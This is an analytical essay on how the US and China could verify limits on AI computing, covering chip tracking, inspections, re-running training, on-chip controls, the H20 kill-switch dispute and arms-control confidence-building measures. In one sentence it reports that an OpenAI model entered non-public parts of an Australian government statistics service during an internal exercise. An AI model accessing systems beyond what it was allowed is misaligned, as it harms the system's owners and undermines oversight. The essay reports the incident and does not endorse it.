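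EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines signal delays with other server data. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, which is all export controls need, but verifying a treaty that limited particular data centers would require identifying the building.

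A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that both companies had Chinese owners, and anyone with an internet connection can rent chips on another continent.

The United States would start with an advantage in counting chips. American companies' records cover many of the chips in Chinese data centers, while China has no comparable records for data centers in Virginia. But the American records don't cover smuggled chips after they change hands, or any chips Huawei makes.

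### Inspectors and informants

Human inspectors could walk through a data center, count the racks, read serial numbers and check that seals are intact. That might be enough to verify a rule that certain chips must stay switched off. But inspectors can't tell by looking at a running chip whether it is training a forbidden model or translating text.

The people who run the chips know how they are used. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each a largely independent way of detecting violations, and three of them rely on these people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These three need little new technology, so states could start using them soon. How well they would work is less clear. If 50 people had to know about a secret training run, and each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least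 one would do so is 64 per cent. With 200 people, it is 98 per cent. A government that picked its most loyal engineers and threatened their families could bring both figures close to zero.

The host has most control over inspections because it can delay visitors or send them home. The visiting side learns how much computing power the host has, how the building is laid out and who works there, which would help it recruit spies or plan an attack.

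### Running part of the computation again

A developer could prove how it trained a model by keeping a record that inspectors can test. It would save a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, together with the code and data used in between. It would give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each item, so that it couldn't alter the record later without their noticing. The inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from the earlier snapshot on a separate computer, and check whether the result matched the later one.

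Suppose the record has 10,000 intervals, and the developer has faked 100 of them to hide what its chips were doing. Inspectors who re-ran 300 intervals would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake, and would use only 3 per cent of the original run's computing power.

Two runs of the same program can differ slightly, because large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order and rounding errors accumulate. The test therefore has to tolerate small differences, and an operator can try to hide cheating within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues also list recognising code and data written to fool this kind of test as an unsolved problem. Even an honest record of one job doesn't show whether the operator left out others, so they would combine re-running with power meters, which show roughly how much work the chips did in total.

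The computer that repeats the work has to hold the model, the code and the data. If the United States or China owned that computer, the other would be handing over its best models, and neither country would accept that.

### Chips that report on themselves

The chips could also keep the record. Many already have some of the necessary features, including secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved software, and the encrypted enclaves that OpenMined used to test models. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave less room for error than any other layer, but they warn of severe security problems because a state would be relying on chips from a supplier it has reason to distrust.

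The chip's designer usually holds the keys that approve new software, so it can change what the chip does years after delivery. A government could do the same by putting pressure on the designer. If a chip needs approval to run, whoever grants that approval can stop the chip from running by withholding it. Baker and colleagues want to require the consent of several parties before anyone uses a verification tool for enforcement.

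### Sensors outside the chips

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. A network tap is a device on the cables that copies this traffic so that software can compare it with the declared work. Power meters and similar sensors provide a cruder check. These two kinds of sensor are two of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme. The other four are the on-chip features and three layers that rely on people.

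Inspectors could attach sensors to existing chips without having to trust the chips. *A system overview* also proposes controlling how information enters and leaves the monitored computers, which is meant to remove the need for chips that both sides trust. The engineering company Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, adds secure erasure. One way is to fill a chip's memory with random data and make the chip prove that it holds all of the data, which leaves no room for a hidden model.

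A power meter shows when a cluster is busy, but the data passing through a network tap may include the model itself. Taps therefore raise the same problem as information barriers for warheads, since neither side can safely rely on a device the other supplied.

### A data center that both sides trust

Harack and colleagues combine several of these methods. They propose installing simple, single-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centers and building a separate data center that both states have checked. The devices could record fingerprints of the work. The separate data center would receive encrypted samples of that work, re-run them, and report only whether they matched and obeyed the rule. Neither state's inspectors would see the other's models.

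Control may be easier to manage if the checking happens in one building. Guards from both countries could watch every door, and every software change could require both governments' signatures. But somebody would have to supply the chips, the building would contain samples of both sides' most valuable secrets, and either government could stop the checking by withholding its signature.

On 24 November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong and Jeffrey Ding, published a survey of verification options. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. Inspections and audits fit best under oversight, re-running and cryptographic records under proof, and special chips, sensors and joint data centers under infrastructure.

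Oversight by each country's own regulator raises the fewest worries about foreign equipment. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that China, the United States and the European Union all have laws or initiatives under which official bodies audit AI safety. However, a rival would have to trust those bodies' reports. A computational proof requires less trust in whoever presents it, but it still has to run on somebody's machine. Shih and colleagues therefore want research on verification that both countries trust from the start, and acknowledge that the methods differ in maturity.

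### Who could do what, and how soon

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues, who give no timeline, found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers of verification until much more research and testing is done.

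Costs are harder to estimate. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the 100,000 chips in the example cost $3 billion. A separate cluster able to re-run 3 per cent of their work would need $90 million of chips. Taps and meters, at an assumed $1,000 a chip, would add another $100 million. Together, these costs are a small share of the data center's price, but large compared with the about €10 million a year that the IAEA spent monitoring Iran's entire nuclear programme.

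| Method | Who designs, makes and installs it | Who updates it and can switch it off | What the controller could learn or do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and location checks | The chip designer writes the software and the data center installs it | The designer updates it; the data center can disconnect | Map a rival's computing power | In early use |
| Inspectors and informants | Each state sends inspectors; staff come forward | The host can refuse entry or intimidate staff | See layout, capacity and personnel | Possible with little preparation |
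| Re-running samples | The developer keeps records; whoever owns the test computer does the checking | The owner of the test computer | Copy models, code and data | Technical problems unsolved |
| Features on the chip | The designer and its factory | The designer, through approved software | See the work and possibly stop it | Basic features common, but not safe against a hostile state |
| Taps and power meters | Either side, or both | The host, unless the casing is tamper-proof | Copy traffic or see when the chips are busy | Devices and analysis need development |
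| Joint data center | Both states, with chips from at least one | Both, if every change needs two signatures | Steal samples or block the checks | Several years away |

### The quarrel over the H20

The United States and China began arguing about who controls this kind of equipment before they had negotiated any limit on AI. In May 2025, eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The bill would require companies such as Nvidia to build location checks into the chips before exporting them (Reuters, 2025). One of the sponsors, Bill Foster, had told Reuters that he also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

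The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. In its notice, the regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for chip tracking and that American experts considered tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It offered no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability. In a commentary the next day, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, told Nvidia to produce convincing proof that its chips were secure.

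Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August that building in a kill switch would be a gift to hackers. He also rejected the comparison with a phone that its owner can find or wipe remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them.

Neither side could easily prove its case. China would have had to find a hidden function among billions of transistors, and Nvidia would have had to show that there was none. China also had a commercial motive, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Chinese officials soon discouraged purchases of the H20, and by the end of August Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on it. The same month, news reports revealed that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers. The devices were in the packaging and the servers,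 not the chips, but they probably made Nvidia's denial less persuasive in Beijing.

Some Chinese buyers don't seem to share their regulator's fear. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents. The review identified Chinese projects worth $3.2 billion that involved restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included state-owned groups, universities and ventures backed by local governments.

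### From optional to compulsory

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers. American law was meanwhile moving towards compulsory checks, though softer ones than the sponsors had first proposed. The earlier text of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required a mechanism that could verify a chip's location. Bill Huizenga, the bill's main sponsor, offered a new version in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) accepts site audits and statements by reliable companies as mechanisms, alongside location signals.

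Huizenga's text also states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, geofencing or changes to hardware. A Chinese official would notice that it doesn't ban these measures either. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* observed that an earlier draft only postponed stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a study. The June text would also let the department record where every exported chip is and who is using it. None of the requirements would apply to chips inside the United States.

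In July, the bill was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill with two other measures against Chinese access to chips, according to a news article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach all three to the final package. One of the other two measures would stop Nvidia from selling its more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the package.

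The chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the checks were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

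On 30 November, under pressure over smuggling, Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no starting date. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) describes the software as a way to verify the location and identity of chips for American export rules. Reber's distinction between software that a customer chooses and a control that somebody else imposes will matter less to a company that can't buy chips without the software.

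Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. If the United States could withdraw that licence, it could shut chips down remotely, as China's regulator said it feared. The accusation against the H20 remains unproven, but American lawmakers have since given China better reasons to worry about later chips.

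### What each government fears

China objected to unequal monitoring long before the H20. While negotiating the nuclear test ban in the 1990s, it opposed letting one country's satellites and other national technical means trigger an inspection, partly because only a few countries had good ones. When it signed the treaty in 1996, it said it opposed any abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage to infringe Chinese sovereignty. It still endorsed verification within the treaty's rules.

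Some Chinese experts want more checking of AI. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong favors tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong argues that people other than the developers can hold these records, and that cryptography can prove some facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data. This approach would suit China better than a system of American licences, because a mathematical proof works the same way whoever checks it.

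American officials worry more about what they might miss. If only a quarter of the $3.2 billion in Chinese projects went on H100s at $30,000 each, that would be about 27,000 chips. Working together, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three and a half months. Any such chips are probably scattered among many owners, but buyers who can evade export controls could presumably also keep chips out of a treaty's registry.

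The other American fear is theft. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation between the two countries. An American laboratory that sent samples of its models to a joint data center would be keeping its main advantage in a building with Chinese guards. Theft by inspectors would do more harm to the country with better models, while the country that depends on the other's chips has more to lose if inspectors turn something off.

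In the worked example, the deal fails if checking adds more than about 0.22 to A's prospects in a fight, and a switch that could disable B's data centers in a crisis might easily add more than that. The switch would also do more lasting harm than an inspector. B can expel inspectors when a deal collapses but can't remove a circuit from its chips, so it could end up worse off than if it had never signed.

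### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is for each country to supply its own sensor, so that two devices watch the same cable. This makes it hard for the host to hide a violation, provided that an alarm from either device leads to an investigation. If both devices had to raise the alarm, the host could program its own not to. Using two devices is less effective at protecting secrets, because one rigged device is enough to leak them. The host would therefore need to control the only line out of the building and read everything sent over it.

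With open designs, engineers in both countries can read the plans for a device, so neither government has to accept the other's description of it. But the factory could add something that isn't in the plans. Baker and colleagues would like to scan finished chips and compare the layout with the published design, and they list this among the challenges that need more research.

Inspectors can also pick devices at random, take them apart and destroy them. Suppose China receives 1,000 sensors and dismantles 50.

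| Sensors with a hidden function | Chance that China picks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 1 | 5% |

Sampling therefore works much better against a kill switch than against theft, because a kill switch has to be in most of the devices to cripple a country's computing, while one bad device might be enough for theft. Even then, the engineers have to recognise the hidden function when they see it. Any later software update would undo the test, since it could change all the remaining devices at once. The two governments would have to forbid updates or approve each one together.

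Putting the joint data center in a third country would keep it off both rivals' territory, but the United States could still control its supply of advanced chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Any of these countries might seem a reasonable host for a US–China project, but each would need American permission to buy the chips. The host would also have to resist pressure and spying from both the United States and China.

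Governments could avoid most of these difficulties by sending inspectors instead of installing devices. Inspectors leave nothing behind that can switch off a data center. They are well suited to checking how many chips are in a building or whether a cluster has stayed shut down. They can't check a limit on what running chips compute, so a state that refuses all foreign devices will have to accept a cruder limit.

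None of these remedies makes an American chip safe for China. But the chips were in Chinese data centers before anyone proposed a treaty, and any hidden switch in them would remain if China refused to sign. The treaty should be judged by how much control its verification equipment would add, and simple external devices would add far less than new functions inside the chips. A sensor that records fingerprints or measures power doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so China could make its own to a common design and let Americans take samples apart. Dual sourcing and open designs can therefore work for the sensors even while the United States leads in chips.

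The joint data center is more difficult because it has to re-run work from the most advanced chips and, for now, would probably need American ones. Guards and a controlled exit could stop those chips from sending secrets out. The two sides could repeat some of the work on Chinese chips to guard against false results from the American ones. This would be slower, and the small differences between chip types would make cheating easier to hide.

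If China replaces its Nvidia chips with its own, it will have less reason to fear a remote shutdown, but the United States will find China's chips harder to count because they won't appear in any American company's sales records. An agreement signed while many Chinese data centers still use Nvidia chips could start with a better count, but China would sign from a weaker position. China would have good reason to insist that the same sensors, inspectors and registry cover data centers in the United States, because the limit would restrain only China if only American inspectors could check.

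## Are confidence-building measures a better route than verification?

The United States and China have not agreed to any verifiable limit on AI, but in 2026 they agreed to discuss its risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. Like the Open Skies flights, these steps are confidence-building measures, meant to prevent misunderstanding, not to prove compliance. Governments accept such measures much more readily than they accept inspectors or sensors, so they can look like a substitute for verification.

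### Two different dangers

Verification deals with a rival that may be arming in secret, while confidence-building measures deal with one that means no harm but looks as if it does. In the opening missile example, a hotline between A and B would not help either side detect cheating, so both would still do better by cheating. A hotline would also be useless in Coe and Vaynman's model, because A never mistakes an innocent act for a guilty one.

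Real governments do make that mistake. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one of two rivals will mistake an accident or an exercise for an attack. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40 per cent. If a telephone call can clear up four cases in five, the chance falls to about 10 per cent without either side giving up any missiles.

Advance notice of exercises also helps. Suppose an army sees 200 large gatherings of troops near its border, of which 190 are exercises and ten are preparations for an attack. Without notice, it can put the chance that any one gathering precedes an attack at only 5 per cent. If its neighbours announce nine exercises in ten and attackers announce nothing, an announced gathering is harmless and an unannounced one has a 34 per cent chance of being preparation for an attack. But if half the attackers announce their preparations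 as exercises, the chance is 3 per cent for an announced gathering and 21 per cent for an unannounced one. The announcements are still informative, but much less so.

Confidence-building measures reveal little. A rival notified that 20,000 soldiers will train in a certain valley in June doesn't learn how good the soldiers are or where their ammunition is. The measures also constrain states very little, since sending the notice is usually all a state has promised to do.

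### From Helsinki to Vienna

The European measures began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised to announce their largest exercises. Inviting foreign observers was optional. The promise was politically but not legally binding, and on Soviet territory it covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep.

In September 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging Poland's government, the Soviet Union held a huge military exercise nearby called Zapad-81. It gave notice but left out the number of troops, which its neighbours most wanted to know, and they had no right to inspect the exercise themselves.

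The same 35 states added that right in the Stockholm Document of September 1986. A state that doubted an announcement could demand an inspection, and the host had to admit its inspectors within 36 hours. They had 48 hours to look around, but the host could keep them out of restricted sites. The Politburo had overruled Marshal Akhromeev on these inspections that August, and he travelled to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept them. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

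The Vienna Document of 1990 added both a yearly exchange of data on forces and visits to check the data. Its members last revised it in 2011, and it now covers 57 states.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | Over 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Optional | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
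| Inspections a state must accept each year | None | Up to 3 | Up to 3, plus up to 15 visits to check data |

The Stockholm Document combined confidence-building with verification, because its inspectors could catch a state that had broken its word. However, they mostly checked whether states had announced their military exercises as promised. The Vienna Document restricts how often states may hold the largest exercises, but not how many troops they may keep near a border.

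The Vienna Document also lets a state skip advance notice of an exercise if the troops themselves had no warning of it, a gap Russia used repeatedly. For Zapad 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just below the level at which they would have had to invite observers, but Western governments thought the real number was several times higher.

### Ukraine asks a question

The Vienna Document lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity. The other state has 48 hours to reply, and if the reply is unsatisfactory, the first can call a meeting. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia about the forces around its borders. Russia did not answer, so Ukraine called a meeting for 15 February, which Russia did not attend. That day, the Russian defence ministry said that some of its troops were returning to base.

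At another meeting on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, the American ambassador estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine.

Answering a question exposes much less than admitting inspectors, so an innocent state has less reason to refuse, and a refusal should be stronger evidence of guilt than it was in Iraq. But Ukraine had used the same procedure in April 2021, during an earlier build-up. Russia stayed away from that meeting as well, and then withdrew many of the troops. Russia maintained that it could move forces within its own territory as it liked, and a government that believes this may ignore the question whatever it is planning.

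The procedure therefore added to the warning, though satellites and intelligence services had already supplied most of it. It also put Russia's silence on record before every other member. It could not restrain Russia, because the only penalty for not answering was damage to Russia's reputation, which was too weak to deter a government about to start a war.

### Declarations about germs, inspections of warheads

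The Biological Weapons Convention has confidence-building measures but no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to submit yearly declarations and expanded them in 1991. The declarations cover high-security laboratories, defensive research, vaccine factories, unusual disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. A small office in Geneva collects them but has no power to check them. For most of the system's history, fewer than half the members sent a declaration in any given year. In recent years about a hundred of nearly 190 have done so.

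From 1995 the members also negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes to it would help. The American delegate, Donald Mahley, argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. In the terms of the worked example, he was claiming that τ would be low and *a* high. This is plausible for biology, where a weapons laboratory can look like any other. But American agencies also had secret germ-defence projects, which the United States had left out of its declarations and newspapers revealed that September. Those projects may have been part of the reason for Mahley's objection.

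The declarations have continued since the protocol failed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required far more than the declarations did, and it did not last. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 18 inspections of the other's bases a year. Between 2011 and 2020 the two countries carried out 328 inspections, and by early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

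Inspectors at missile bases could choose a missile and count its warheads, which satellites can't do. The host kept the warheads covered to hide their design. Suppose one side had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. Inspectors who checked ten missiles at random in a year would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile.

The treaty and the right to inspect expired on 5 February 2026, but inspections had stopped in March 2020, when the two governments suspended them because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the exchange of data ended that year. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's limits and continue to give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, which requires a day's warning so that neither side mistakes a test for an attack.

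Missile launch notifications outlasted New START inspections, and declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention outlasted the draft verification protocol, but that doesn't make them better measures. Russia could punish the United States over Ukraine by shutting out its inspectors, but had nothing to gain from an American officer misreading a test launch. Such measures survive partly because they require so little that no government needs to leave them.

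### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to government talks about AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the countries tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks.

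By the end of Xi's visit, the US and Chinese governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House statement does not define an incident. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

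Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

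| Step | What each government has agreed to do | What the other can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Whether officials are sharing what they know |
| Incident channel | Set up a way to communicate about AI incidents | Whether the other side has had an incident and kept quiet |
| Human control | By Bessent's account, involve a human in any major military operation | Whether the human or the software really made the decision |

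The promise about human control would be very hard to verify even if both governments wanted to, because it concerns what happens inside a command post in the minutes before an attack and leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. Even a commander with ten seconds to approve a software-generated list of targets would count as human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

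The channel could be more useful, because AI systems can cause accidents that look deliberate. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, Beijing might well have suspected an American attack, and a prompt call could have helped. But OpenAI would first have had to notice and tell Washington, which would then have had to decide that the event was worth reporting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

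A report also reveals to a rival what a model can do and how its developer lost control of it. And a government that had launched a deliberate attack could use the channel to call it an accident.

A communication channel also doesn't oblige anyone to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. A government that sees talking as a reward for good behaviour may think a crisis is the wrong time for it.

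### Do small measures lead to larger ones?

Supporters of these steps hope they will make later verification easier. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Bessent also expected the two governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Using similar tests would make it easier to check compliance with a later rule that required testing.

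The best historical evidence is how quickly Moscow accepted more inspections after Stockholm. It agreed to inspections of military exercises in September 1986 and to inspectors at a missile factory 15 months later. In 1990 it signed a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft across Europe and provided for many more inspections. American and Soviet scientists also ran joint experiments on measuring nuclear tests. Egel and Vaynman (2021) say in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that these experiments changed both sides' view of what the instruments could do.

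However, Gorbachev's change of policy could explain the whole sequence. His government would probably have accepted inspectors at Votkinsk even if nobody had visited an exercise near Minsk. The biological weapons declarations are much less encouraging, because forty years after states agreed to them there is still no verification protocol. Familiarity may help governments that already want more openness, but there is little evidence that it persuades other governments to want it. The joint experiments are a better model than the declarations because they answered a technical question that was holding up a particular treaty.

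### Can they give cover to a cheat?

A less hopeful view is that confidence-building measures take the place of verification and let a party seeking advantage look cooperative. The strongest evidence comes from the Soviet Union, which ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history but left it out of the declarations it submitted under the Biological Weapons Convention from 1987. Russia admitted to the programme in its 1992 declaration, after defectors had described it and the Soviet government had fallen.

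Some U.S. officials who support the AI dialogue openly oppose limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but warned against letting it "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A government that holds this view can point to its talks with China when anyone asks for stronger measures.

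But small measures can crowd out verification only if it was otherwise possible. Even without a channel, the two governments seem unlikely to have signed a verified AI limit in 2026. The Soviet declarations didn't stop governments from negotiating a protocol either, and the United States rejected that protocol for other reasons.

False declarations help a cheat most when other states relax because of them. If China kept the same defences after the Shenzhen statement, an American government that broke the promise would have gained little from making it. The danger comes when a state gives up something, such as a weapon or a way of monitoring its rivals, in return for a promise it can't check.

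### Narrow deals with little checking

Some agreements fall between a hotline and a fully verified treaty because they set a real rule, but one so narrow that it needs hardly any cooperative monitoring. Egel and Vaynman argue that such deals should be taken seriously because rivals don't have to trust each other to make an agreement, as long as each believes that the other benefits from it, and because states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. They also warn that domestic pressure for more transparency than compliance requires can sink a deal. If that is right, a negotiator who can't get inspectors might do better to narrow the rule than to abandon it.

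The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good example of a confidence-building measure. It banned warships from aiming their guns at each other in mock attacks. A captain could see whether a passing ship was breaking the rule, so the agreement needed no inspectors. The two navies met every year to go through their complaints.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. The lists would help an attacker, but each government decides what to put on its own list, so neither has to reveal a site it wants to hide. The promise therefore protects only the sites that a government is willing to name.

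When one of these rules is broken, the state that suffers the breach knows at once that it has happened and who did it. That would be difficult to reproduce for AI. Suppose the United States and China promised not to let AI agents break into each other's nuclear command systems. The victim might discover an intrusion without knowing who had sent the agents, and a third country or a criminal group could have imitated the other country. The incident channel would be of some use, since the victim could ask the other government about the intrusion.

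The governments could also copy the Vienna Document and announce large training runs 42 days ahead. But satellites could not reveal an unannounced run, and the notices would not restrict training. They could also do some harm, because a laboratory that learns a rival is about to train its largest model might cut back on safety, as in the race model. An agreement to report accidents and dangerous failures would reveal less about who is ahead and more about risks the rivals may share.
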